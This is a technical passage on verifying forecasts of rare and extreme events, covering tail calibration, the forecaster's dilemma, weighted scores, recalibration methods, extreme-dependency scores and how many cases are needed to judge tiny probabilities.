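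For heat, the best evidence favours the AI ensembles, although it covers only one year and ECMWF has since made its ensemble's grid finer. This evidence does not make single AI forecasts reliable when taken at face value, since both sides agree that they predict too few record-breaking events.

Neither side has settled whether AI models can extrapolate. A local record may be ordinary weather elsewhere, so a model may have learned from similar events in other regions. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly for this reason. They also note that AI models tend to underpredict the intensity of the strongest tropical cyclones. Wessel and colleagues recommend retraining the models without the extreme events in their data, which would test more directly how much the forecasts depend on similar events in the training data.

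## Calibration for extreme outcomes

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) improved the Brier score for forecasts of heat records but made the forecasts overestimate how many records would occur. A distribution that fits ordinary weather well can still give the wrong probabilities for extremes, and the usual test of calibration is poor at detecting this error.

### What the usual test misses

When forecasters give a whole distribution for a quantity such as tomorrow's rainfall, analysts check it by finding the position of each outcome in its forecast distribution. If the forecast gave a 70% chance of at most 12 mm and 12 mm fell, the position is 0.7. Statisticians call this position the probability integral transform. For calibrated forecasts, a tenth of the positions are below 0.1, another tenth are between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so their histogram is flat.

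A forecaster can pass this test with absurd forecasts. Suppose the wind on a ridge is always between 10 and 20 m/s, with every speed in that range equally likely. Each morning the forecaster tosses a coin. After heads, he says the wind is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 m/s, and after tails, anywhere between 10 and 30 m/s. The positions run from 0.5 to 1 after heads and from 0 to 0.5 after tails, so the histogram is flat. This example adapts one from *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025).

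The wind exceeds 19 m/s on 10% of days. The forecaster gives this a 5% chance after heads and a 55% chance after tails, which averages 30%, three times the true frequency. He also gives winds above 20 m/s an average chance of 25%, though they never occur. The histogram does not reveal that he overestimates the chance of high winds, because his errors cancel out when all wind speeds are combined.

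The test is weak in the tail even when no errors cancel. If a forecast distribution is right up to its 99th percentile and wrong beyond it, at most 1% of the positions are out of place. With 10,000 cases, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether positions are evenly spread, rejects forecasts only if the discrepancy reaches about 1.4 percentage points, so it would nearly always pass such forecasts.

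### Occurrence and severity

Allen and colleagues define tail calibration by two conditions on outcomes above a high threshold *t*. One concerns occurrence, or how often outcomes exceed the threshold:

occurrence ratio = (share of outcomes above *t*) / (average forecast probability of exceeding *t*)

This should be close to 1. The ridge forecaster's ratio at 19 m/s is one-third.

The other condition concerns severity, or how far outcomes exceed the threshold when they do. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of an outcome of at most *x*, an outcome *y* above the threshold has the position

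(*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*))

within the part of the forecast distribution above *t*. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance of more than 50 mm of rain and a 1% chance of more than 80 mm. If 80 mm falls, its position above the 50 mm threshold is (0.99 − 0.96)/0.04, or 0.75. These positions should also be evenly spread between 0 and 1.

Strictly, both conditions must hold in the limit as *t* approaches the largest possible outcome, but in practice analysts check a few high thresholds. The occurrence condition uses a ratio because the difference between two tiny probabilities is tiny even when one is ten times the other.

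A forecaster can meet either condition, occurrence or severity, and fail the other. One who gives every rainfall above 50 mm ten times its true probability has the severity right, because the relative chances of 60 mm and 80 mm are correct, but the occurrence badly wrong. Allen and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, in which the typical size of outcomes varies from day to day and the forecaster draws each day's typical size at random from the same range. Her average probability of exceeding any threshold is correct. But very large outcomes come mainly on days when the true typical size is large, and her forecasts are no higher on those days, on average, so outcomes above the threshold are far larger than she expected.

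A forecast can be tail-calibrated without having skill. Issuing the long-run distribution of rainfall every day meets both conditions, just as a constant base-rate forecast is calibrated for a yes-or-no event. Allen and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the information available beforehand and repeating the checks within each group. In their simulation of a million cases, the long-run distribution passed the checks on the pooled cases but failed after grouping.

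Proper scores cannot replace these checks. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that for any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Such a forecast can be made by mixing a very small share of a distribution with a heavier tail into the true one. The smaller the share, the less the expected score changes, but the heavier tail still dominates at sufficiently extreme values. Allen and colleagues extend the result to several scores used together.

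### Rain forecasts for central Europe

Allen and colleagues applied their checks to one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, which gave 81,548 pairs of forecast and measurement. They used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles.

The study compared four forecasts based on ECMWF's 51-run ensemble. The first was the raw ensemble, and the second was a bell-shaped logistic distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. The other two used ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) to correct the ensemble, one with a logistic distribution and one with a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavier upper tail. Both EMOS versions were fitted by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over 20 years of past forecasts.

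| Forecast | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | Too wet and too narrow | Poor, and worse at higher thresholds |
| Smoothed ensemble | Worse than raw | Better than raw, but still poor |
| EMOS, logistic | Much better than raw | Poor, with too light a tail |
| EMOS, GEV | Much better than raw | Good in the diagrams, mixed in formal tests |

The logistic version of EMOS passes the usual check, and its CRPS is about 1% better than that of the GEV version. A weather service that relied on these two measures would therefore choose the logistic version and understate the risk of heavy rain.

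The evidence for the GEV version is weaker than the diagrams suggest. At 10 and 15 mm, the tests decisively rejected the other three forecasts on both occurrence and severity. For the GEV version, the severity test gave *p*-values of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 at 5, 10 and 15 mm, and the occurrence test gave 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04. At the 5% level, it fails one of the two tests at each threshold.

The high *p*-value for severity at 15 mm may partly reflect the smaller number of cases, since only about 400 measurements would exceed a 99.5th percentile. On the other hand, the tests assume independent cases, and neighbouring stations record the same storms, which makes the *p*-values too small. The GEV version is clearly the best of the four, but these tests cannot establish that its tail is correct.

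### The forecaster's dilemma

Most people look at disaster forecasts only after a disaster. In 2011 Italy put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official the next year, and the scientists were not acquitted until 2015. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use this case, and the praise for economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, to illustrate that if people judge forecasts only on the cases where disaster struck, the best strategy is to always predict disaster.

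Scoring forecasts only on the occasions when the event happened can reverse their ranking, as Finley's tornado forecasts show. If his "tornado" and "no tornado" forecasts are read as probabilities of 28% and 0.9%, his Brier score on the 51 occasions with a tornado is 0.73, while someone who always said 100% would score a perfect 0. Over all 2,803 occasions, Finley would score 0.015 and the other forecaster 0.98.

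Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, outcomes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, one-third of which is predictable. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and states the remaining uncertainty correctly. The base-rate forecaster always issues the long-run distribution. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

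| | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Base-rate forecaster | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has by far the worst score over all 10,000 cases but the best score on the 5% with the highest outcomes. Even perfect forecasts look too low before extreme outcomes, here by 1.37 on average. The extremist's forecasts are too high by 1.13 on average, so they are closer to the outcomes in these cases.

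When Lerch and colleagues made most of the variation predictable, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict. They suggest earthquakes and the economy as examples.

They also found it in forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to mid-2011. Over all quarters, a model that let its coefficients and volatility change over time had a better (lower) CRPS for the current quarter than a simpler model that kept them constant, 0.292 compared with 0.330. In the roughly 10% of quarters when growth was below 0.1%, the simpler model scored better, with 0.654 compared with 0.659 for the current quarter and 0.870 compared with 0.970 four quarters ahead.

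Those comparisons use only about 11 quarters, so chance may have contributed. The inflation results are harder to attribute to chance. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

A milder approach would keep every case but count disasters more heavily. This also rewards dishonest forecasts. Suppose an evaluator multiplies a proper score *S*(*F*, *y*) by a weight *w*(*y*) that depends on the outcome. If outcomes have the density *g*, the expected score of a forecast *F* is

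∫ *w*(*y*) *g*(*y*) *S*(*F*, *y*) d*y*

Let *c* be the integral of *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*). The expected score of *F* is then *c* times its expected score if outcomes had the density *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*)/*c*. Since *S* is proper, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting that density instead of the true density *g*, which means scaling the probability of each outcome in proportion to its weight.

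If an event has a true chance of 1% and the Brier score counts ten times as much when the event happens, a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting 9.2%. With a weight of 99, the best forecast is 50%. Scoring only the cases where the event happens makes the best forecast 100%, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

The threshold-weighted CRPS, the weighted score from the wind studies, avoids this because its weights *w*(*z*) depend on the threshold *z* and not on the outcome:

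threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1[*y* ≤ *z*])² d*z*

Here 1[*y* ≤ *z*] is 1 if the outcome is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. At each threshold, forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe, and this remains true when the scores are multiplied by fixed positive weights and added. Ordinary days still count, because someone who gives an 80% chance of exceeding *z* on a calm day receives a penalty of 0.64*w*(*z*). In the simulation, counting only thresholds above 1.64 ranked the perfect forecaster first again and gave the extremist a score about 30 times worse. For US growth, weighting the thresholds put the more flexible model back ahead at both ranges.

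This remedy can favour the worse forecast when extremes are scarce. If no outcome in the record exceeds the thresholds included in the score, the score depends only on the probabilities that forecasters gave to exceeding them, and the lowest probabilities get the best score. In simulations with 100 cases and a heavy-tailed true distribution, Lerch and colleagues found that raising the threshold made tests based on such scores more likely to favour a forecast with too light a tail. Tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score were often at least as good at identifying the better forecast.

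Evaluators who look only at cases where a disaster occurred reward forecasters who overstate the risk. If they instead put all the weight on disasters when scoring a record that contains none, they reward forecasters who understate it.

### Training a model for tail calibration

If ordinary scores barely register the tail, a model trained to minimise them may learn a poor one. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, added a penalty to the quantity that the model minimises:

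average CRPS + *γ* × tail miscalibration

The number *γ* sets how much weight the tail gets. To measure tail miscalibration, the *n* outcomes above the threshold are sorted by their positions within the upper part of the forecast distribution, and each position is multiplied by the occurrence ratio. Tail miscalibration is the average distance of these results from 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on up to 1. This distance is close to zero if both conditions for tail calibration hold.

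They tested the penalty on three-day wind forecasts from the UK Met Office's ensemble at 124 stations, with a threshold of 12.5 m/s, about the 97.5th percentile. They used three models: EMOS, a neural network that outputs the centre and width of a distribution, and a generative network that produces a sample of possible wind speeds without assuming any type of distribution. They trained the models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months.

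They also tried adding the threshold-weighted CRPS instead of the penalty. The table shows how each addition changed the results on the test data when *γ* was 5, compared with training on the CRPS alone. Positive numbers are improvements. The results for the two networks are averages over 100 training runs.

| Model and addition | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS, tail penalty | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
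| EMOS, weighted CRPS | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Distribution network, tail penalty | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
| Distribution network, weighted CRPS | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network, tail penalty | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network, weighted CRPS | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |

EMOS was already well calibrated overall, so the 187% increase in its miscalibration started from a low level. The improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms.

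The weighted CRPS looks like the better choice on these results. It improved tail calibration by 45% to 49% in all three models and hardly affected the overall score, whereas the gain from the penalty ranged from 2% to 65%. The trade-off between tail calibration and overall score was sharper for British wind forecasts in 2024, when the correction used only errors above a threshold. Keeping the ordinary CRPS in the mixture seems to prevent most of the loss in overall score.

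The repeated training runs are also direct evidence that models with similar ordinary scores can differ widely in the tail. The 100 versions of the distribution network differed only in their random starting values and the random order of training. They had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but above the threshold some were fairly well calibrated and others were badly miscalibrated. Both additions made the versions much more alike in the tail.

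Wessel and colleagues also tried penalising only errors in severity. This improved the distribution above the threshold but made every other measure much worse, because the penalty did not depend on how often the model predicted strong winds. They compare this to the forecaster's dilemma.

A wind of 12.5 m/s is only a strong breeze on the Beaufort scale. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study higher thresholds but had too little data.

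### Outcome-conditional recalibration

Services that cannot retrain a model can try to correct its tail afterwards. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, propose a method that handles severity and occurrence in turn:

1. Divide the possible outcomes into intervals, such as electricity prices below zero and several ranges above it.
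2. For each interval, take the past cases whose outcomes fell in it, and find each outcome's position within that part of its forecast distribution. Use isotonic regression to find the correction that spreads these positions evenly.
3. Multiply the forecast probability of each interval by a constant, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Choose the constants so that, over all past cases, the average forecast probability of each interval equals the frequency of outcomes in it.
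4. Join the corrected pieces into one distribution.

The method does not reward exaggeration, even though step 2 selects cases by their outcomes, which Lerch and colleagues warn against. Step 2 uses only how outcomes are distributed within an interval. If outcomes follow the forecast distributions, those above a threshold follow the part of each distribution above that threshold. Their positions are then already evenly spread, so the correction does not change a perfect forecaster's distributions.

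Step 3 uses every case, so it corrects forecasters who predict disaster too often. On average, Lerch's extremist forecaster gives about an 80% chance of exceeding a level that outcomes exceed 5% of the time. Step 3 would lower that average to 5%.

The method therefore avoids the dilemma, but it does not guarantee full calibration, because matching the average probability does not make each probability right. With only two intervals, step 3 multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same constant. For the flood agency that forecast 20% and 1% when the true frequencies were 5% and 0.05%, the constant is about 0.08, which changes the forecasts to 2% and 0.08%. The average is now correct, but the higher forecast is less than half what it should be and the lower one is too high. The order of the forecasts does not change, so the AUC stays the same.

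Wessel and Allen tested the method on forecasts of hourly German electricity prices for 2019 and 2020. Prices fall below zero when generation exceeds demand, which happened in 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020. The original neural network was well calibrated overall but predicted negative prices that were too extreme. Outcome-conditional recalibration cut its severity error for negative prices from 0.061 to 0.005, while the error was 0.064 after ordinary recalibration of the whole distribution.

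The correction improved only severity calibration. The original forecasts implied 6% too few hours with negative prices, the corrected ones implied 5% too many, and the CRPS became about 2% worse. Wessel and Allen also report the best severity calibration on all ten of their benchmark data sets, but each interval in those tests held a fifth of the outcomes, so the tests did not involve rare events.

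The correction also depends on having enough past cases in each interval. For electricity prices, it was re-estimated every week from the previous 182 days, or 4,368 hours. At the frequencies observed, such a period would contain roughly 80 to 150 hours with negative prices, many of them from the same few days. It would probably contain no once-in-a-decade prices, so a service could not use it to correct forecasts of them.

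### Extending the tail beyond the data

Where observations run out, forecasters need a theory of how the tail continues. The standard one is extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold *t* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

chance of exceeding *t* + *x*, given that the outcome exceeds *t* = (1 + *ξx*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

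The scale *σ* sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape *ξ* sets how quickly the tail thins out. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*x*/*σ*), and when *ξ* is negative there is a largest possible outcome. Allen and colleagues prove that if the outcomes and the forecasts both satisfy the theory's assumptions and the occurrence ratio is right, tail calibration is equivalent to forecasting the correct shape and scale.

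The difficulty is estimating the shape. Suppose rainfall exceeds 50 mm on 1% of days and *σ* is 10 mm. The chance of exceeding 100 mm then depends heavily on *ξ*:

| Shape *ξ* | How often rainfall exceeds 100 mm |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | Never |
| 0 | About once in 41 years |
| 0.2 | About once in 9 years |

With 100 exceedances, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.1 when its true value is near zero, so a 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.2 and include the *ξ* values in all three rows. Collecting 100 exceedances would take 27 years of daily measurements.

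The theory also assumes that the largest outcomes have the same causes as moderately large ones, as does any method for inferring extremes from measured amounts. It applies only to quantities whose smaller values forecasters can measure, such as rainfall or wind speed. If an event either happens or does not, and there are no recorded near misses, forecasters can learn only from the occasions when it did or did not happen.

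## How many cases it takes to judge forecasts of rare events

When a type of event leaves no near misses, analysts can only count the events themselves. According to a short account hosted by CAWCR, chance has a large effect on any score when there are so few events. Most scores also approach a fixed value as events get rarer, so good and bad forecasters get similar scores. Statisticians have found scores that avoid this second problem, but no score can make up for the shortage of events.

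### Why most scores shrink as events get rarer

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, studied 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir, an observatory in Scotland, from 1998 to 2003. The forecasts came from the UK Met Office's 12 km weather model. Nearly half of the measured totals were zero, and about a tenth exceeded 5 mm.

They turned the rainfall amounts into yes-or-no events by setting a threshold, then raised it to make the event rarer. At each step they adjusted the threshold for forecast rain so that the model predicted the event exactly as often as it happened. They compared the model with random forecasts and with persistence forecasts, which repeat the rain of the previous six hours.

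All the hit rates fell towards zero as the threshold rose. Stephenson and his co-authors describe the fall with a simple rule:

hit rate ≈ *κ* × *p*^*δ*

Here *p* is the base rate, *κ* is a constant, and *δ* sets how quickly the hit rate falls as the event gets rarer. Someone who predicts the event at random on 1% of occasions catches 1% of the events, so *δ* is 1. A perfect forecaster catches every event, however rare, so *δ* is 0. At Eskdalemuir, *δ* was about 0.21 for the Met Office and 0.48 for persistence.

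If the Met Office's forecasts followed this rule exactly, with *κ* equal to 1, their scores would change as follows:

| Base rate | Hit rate | Share correct | Peirce score | Gilbert's score | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 92.3% | 0.57 | 0.40 | 35 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 98.8% | 0.37 | 0.23 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 99.8% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 390 |

As events become rarer, the same model seems to get better by the share correct and the odds ratio, and worse by the other measures. The share correct approaches 100%, the odds ratio grows without limit, and the Peirce and Gilbert scores approach zero. This happens to any system that beats random forecasts but whose hit rate falls to zero.

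The limits can mislead researchers. Stephenson and his co-authors cite a 2004 study of rain forecasts in which the odds ratio rose with the threshold while other scores fell. Given how hit rates usually fall as the threshold rises, the odds ratio would have risen whether or not heavy rain has clearer precursors than lighter rain. But the study took the rise as a sign of clearer precursors and dismissed the falling scores as artefacts.

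Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, correct a common misunderstanding about why scores fall as events get rarer. A score is independent of the base rate if it depends only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, as the Peirce score does. If a season brings more tornadoes of the usual kind, the Peirce score should stay about the same. Raising a rainfall threshold, however, changes the forecasting task, and the Peirce score then falls because the model catches a smaller share of the heavier rain.

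### The extreme dependency score and its successors

The extreme dependency score (EDS) measures how quickly the hit rate falls instead of how high it is. With *H* for the hit rate,

EDS = (ln *p* − ln *H*) / (ln *p* + ln *H*)

If *H* = *p*^*δ*, the EDS equals (1 − *δ*)/(1 + *δ*), which does not depend on the base rate. Random forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 1. At Eskdalemuir, the EDS settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for persistence at thresholds below 5 mm, and stayed close to those values for heavier rain.

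A forecaster can have a high EDS and still miss most rare events. Under the same rule, a system with a score of 0.65 would catch only about 5% of events that happen one time in a million.

The EDS also doesn't count false alarms, so anyone can get a perfect score by always forecasting the event. Finley's tornado forecasts have an EDS of 0.74, but a warning for every district twice a day would have scored 1. Ferro and Stephenson show that forecasters who give an event any chance above zero expect a better EDS if they forecast it. The score depends on the base rate too. In one of their invented examples, the EDS drops from 0.59 to 0.34 when the base rate rises from 10% to 30%, even though the hit rate stays at 0.55 and the false-alarm rate at 0.05.

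Their remedy is the extremal dependence index (EDI), which replaces the base rate with the false-alarm rate *F*:

EDI = (ln *F* − ln *H*) / (ln *F* + ln *H*)

In the invented example the EDI is 0.67 at both base rates. When forecasters predict a rare event as often as it happens, *F* is close to *p*, so the EDI approaches the same limit as the EDS. A symmetric version, SEDI, has extra terms that keep the score the same if the labels "event" and "non-event" are swapped:

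SEDI = (ln *F* − ln *H* − ln(1 − *F*) + ln(1 − *H*)) / (ln *F* + ln *H* + ln(1 − *F*) + ln(1 − *H*))

ECMWF notes that no score available before SEDI met all the requirements for verifying forecasts of rare events, and that researchers have since used SEDI to check rain forecasts from the Met Office and ECMWF.

Ferro and Stephenson recommend calculating all these scores only after adjusting the forecasts to predict the event as often as it happens, and reporting the original bias separately. Like the AUC, the scores therefore describe how well the forecasts could do if users corrected for their bias. The unadjusted Eskdalemuir forecasts predicted about 20% too many events at low thresholds and about 10% too few above 4 mm.

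A score that doesn't shrink as events become rarer can still be very uncertain. The standard error that Stephenson and his co-authors give for the EDS implies a 95% interval of about 0.65 ± 0.04 at a base rate of 10%, where the Eskdalemuir record contains about 630 events. At 1%, there are 63 events and the interval widens to ± 0.09. At 0.1%, there are six events and the interval widens to ± 0.28, which extends almost down to the score for persistence. Even these intervals assume that six-hour periods are independent, although one storm can last through several.

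Forecasters can reduce the uncertainty by estimating *κ* and *δ* from moderately rare events and extending the rule to rarer ones. According to CAWCR's account, including more common events makes the estimates more precise, but the rule fits those events less well. Like other ways of extending a tail beyond the data, the method also assumes that the rarest events follow the same pattern as the moderately rare ones.

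Scores for probability forecasts also shrink as events get rarer. Ferro (2017), in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, points out that a forecast that always gives the base rate *p* has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which approaches the perfect score of zero. Good forecasts may then differ so little in score that ranking them takes a great deal of data.

He gives an example in which the usual score picks the wrong forecast. Suppose an event happens 1% of the time and each of an ensemble's 50 runs has a chance *f* of producing it, independently of the others and of the outcome. The expected Brier score is

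*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)/50

The last term comes from random variation among the runs. An ensemble that never predicts the event (*f* = 0) scores 0.0100, slightly better than the 0.0101 it would score with the correct *f* of 1%. Ferro's "fair" Brier score subtracts an estimate of this term, so the correct *f* gives the best expected score.

### Whether only the Peirce score suits rare, severe events

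Ebert and Milne argue that, of the skill scores in the literature for yes-or-no forecasts, only the Peirce score is adequate for rare and severe events. They set three conditions:

- The score should correct for successes that a guesser would have by chance, which rules out the share correct.
- It should take the events as given and judge the forecasts against them. Ebert and Milne call this the right direction of fit, an idea they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If a detective's list of a shopper's purchases is wrong, the detective must change the list, but a shopper who buys the wrong thing must change the purchase. Forecasters are in the detective's position.
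- It should penalise a miss more than a false alarm, because failing to warn of a disaster is usually worse than warning of one that doesn't come.

The Clayton score fails the second condition. It subtracts the share of "no" forecasts that an event followed from the share of "yes" forecasts that an event followed, so it starts from the forecasts. The Heidke score, which compares the number of correct forecasts with the number expected by chance, fails the third because it treats both errors alike. Ebert and Milne illustrate the differences with two invented records. The EDI row is an addition to their example:

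| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5 | 1 |
| Misses | 1 | 5 |
| Correct forecasts of no event | 500 | 500 |
| Share correct | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Peirce score | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Heidke score | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Clayton score | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| EDI | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The example is not quite fair, because the two forecasters faced different occasions, with six events in A and ten in B. But the same conclusion follows from the formula, in which each miss lowers the Peirce score by 1 divided by the number of events, and each false alarm lowers it by 1 divided by the number of non-events. In Finley's record, a miss therefore counts 54 times as much as a false alarm.

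That ratio depends on how rare the event is, not on what the errors cost. Forecasters get the best expected Peirce score by warning whenever the chance of an event exceeds its base rate. This rule suits people for whom the cost of protection, divided by the loss it prevents, equals the base rate. Ebert and Milne mention the Trans-Canada Highway at Rogers Pass, where more than 130 avalanche paths threaten a 40 km stretch of road. When to close it depends on the cost of closure and the danger to drivers, not just on how often avalanches occur.

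Ebert and Milne accept that the Peirce score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score does, and regard this as an advantage. The choice of score affects avalanche warnings. One forecasting method finds the past days most similar to today and issues a warning if avalanches occurred on at least *k* of them. In a 2004 comparison that Ebert and Milne re-examine, the best *k* for the Swiss and Scottish data was 2 and 3 respectively by the Peirce score, and 3 and 5 by the Heidke score. Avalanches happened on 7% of occasions in the Swiss data and 20% in the Scottish data, so neither case is rare by the 5% convention.

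The condition about direction of fit also has a drawback. Whatever the value of *k*, at least 70% of the Swiss warnings were false alarms. Ebert and Milne reject this figure as a measure of skill, even to break ties. But a skier who hears a warning needs to know how often avalanches follow warnings, which is a matter of calibration, so their argument is best read as being about discrimination.

Ebert and Milne revised the paper after an open review in the autumn of 2021, with comments from Krister Kristensen, Karl Birkeland and R. S. Purves. One objection was that the paper neglected machine learning. In reply, Ebert and Milne added an argument that F1, a popular measure in that field, does not correct for chance and mixes the two directions of fit. Purves also felt that they had not done justice to his earlier work with colleagues on avalanche forecasts. Neither objection concerned the three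 conditions. Ebert and Milne also softened the preprint's claim that there was "only one proper skill score" for such forecasts (2021).

A stronger objection is that Ebert and Milne's list of scores leaves out the EDS and its successors, such as the EDI. On their example, the EDI meets all three conditions: it has the right direction of fit, because it depends only on the hit rate and false-alarm rate; it is zero for random forecasts; and it ranks A above B. Unlike the Peirce score, it also need not shrink as events get rarer. This matters a good deal when comparing forecasts of moderate events with forecasts of extreme ones, but little when comparing two forecasters of the same event.

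### What a record without events can show

For many disasters the record contains no events, so the hit rate is undefined and none of these scores can help, though the record can still rule out high probabilities.

Suppose an event has the same chance *p* on each of *n* independent occasions. The chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the upper bound for *p* is the value that makes an event-free record only 5% likely:

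(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 event-free cases the chance is below about 3%, after 300 it is below 1%, and after 30,000 it is below 0.01%. If one event has occurred in *n* cases, the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*.

The bound means that if *p* were any higher, a record with no events would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true chance is close to 3/*n*, since an event that can never happen would give the same record. Nor does it mean that there is a 95% probability that *p* is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on what one believed beforehand.

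When the chance of disaster varies between cases, the bound applies to the average. Suppose that 297 of 300 cases carry no risk and the other three each have a 50% chance of disaster. If all three pass safely, which happens one time in eight, the analyst would correctly conclude that the average chance is below 1% (it is 0.5%). But anyone who applied that bound to a fourth dangerous case would greatly underestimate its 50% risk.

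The same arithmetic can be used to test forecasts. If someone gives an event a 1% chance on each of 300 occasions and it never happens, the record is evidence at the 5% level that the forecasts were too high. If the true chance is 1% and a forecaster says one in a million, there is a 95% chance of at least one event within 300 cases. A single event would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low, because they imply only a 0.03% chance of any event in that many cases. In both examples, the number of cases needed is about 3 divided by the larger of the forecast and true probabilities.

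### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) are much more pessimistic. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can tell from a forecaster's track record whether they exaggerate very small risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true chance of every event they forecast. These chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true chance, and G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true chance is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor find that F would need about a hundred million forecasts by the logarithmic score, and a trillion by the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score. They therefore call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

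In their argument, *ε* is G's minimum of 1%. The forecasts differ only for a share *ε* of events, and for those events F's expected advantage is of the order of *ε* by the logarithmic score and *ε*² by the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is of the order of *ε*² and *ε*³ respectively. Each forecaster's average score over *N* events also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly √(0.1/*N*). To distinguish F's advantage from this chance variation, *N* must be of the order of 1/*ε*⁴, or a hundred million events, for the logarithmic score and 1/*ε*⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

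The result depends on the assumption that F and G forecast different sets of events. Even someone who knows every true chance gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and about 0.01 on events with a 1% chance. If G happens to get slightly more of the low-chance events, G will have the better average. F's expected Brier score advantage is only 0.0000003 per forecast, so it takes an enormous number of forecasts for the effect of this luck to become smaller than that.

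### The same comparison on shared events

In forecasting tournaments, everyone usually answers the same questions. If F and G forecast the same events, they state the same probability for 99% of them and get identical scores on those whatever the outcome, so those events no longer add noise to the comparison.

The following figures are a new calculation, not Narayanan and Kapoor's. Consider an event whose true chance *p* is below *ε*. By the logarithmic score, G gains ln(*ε*/*p*) on F if it happens, and F gains about *ε* − *p* on G if it doesn't. Weighting these by their probabilities and averaging over all events gives F an expected lead of *ε*²/4 per forecast. The variance of the difference is also about *ε*²/4. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, so

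*N* ≈ 1.645² × variance / (expected lead)²

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's expected lead per forecast | *ε*²/4 | *ε*³/3 |
| Variance of the difference, different events | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Forecasts needed, different events | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Variance of the difference, same events | *ε*²/4 | *ε*⁴/3 |
| Forecasts needed, same events | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Forecasts needed, same events, all true chances below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

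If the forecasters are scored on different events, even more forecasts are needed than Narayanan and Kapoor roughly estimated, mainly because F's expected lead is only *ε*²/4 by the logarithmic score and *ε*³/3 by the Brier score. If they are scored on the same events, about 100,000 forecasts are enough by either score. Only about 1,000 of those concern events with a true chance below 1%, so a tournament limited to such events would need about 1,000 questions.

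The judgment would still depend on only a handful of events. The true chances in those 1,000 cases average 0.5%, so F's forecasts imply about five events, while G's constant 1% forecast implies ten. The comparison depends on whether the number that occurred looks more like five or ten. Even if F is right, nine or more events would occur about 7% of the time. The formula is also only a rough guide with so few events.

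Even when the two forecast different events, counting events is a better test than comparing average scores. An analyst can take all the occasions on which G forecast 1% and count the events that occurred, which should be about half the number G's forecasts imply. About 3,000 such forecasts would give a 95% chance of rejecting G's figure at the 5% level. Collecting that many would take about 300,000 forecasts in all, which is a lot but far fewer than a trillion.

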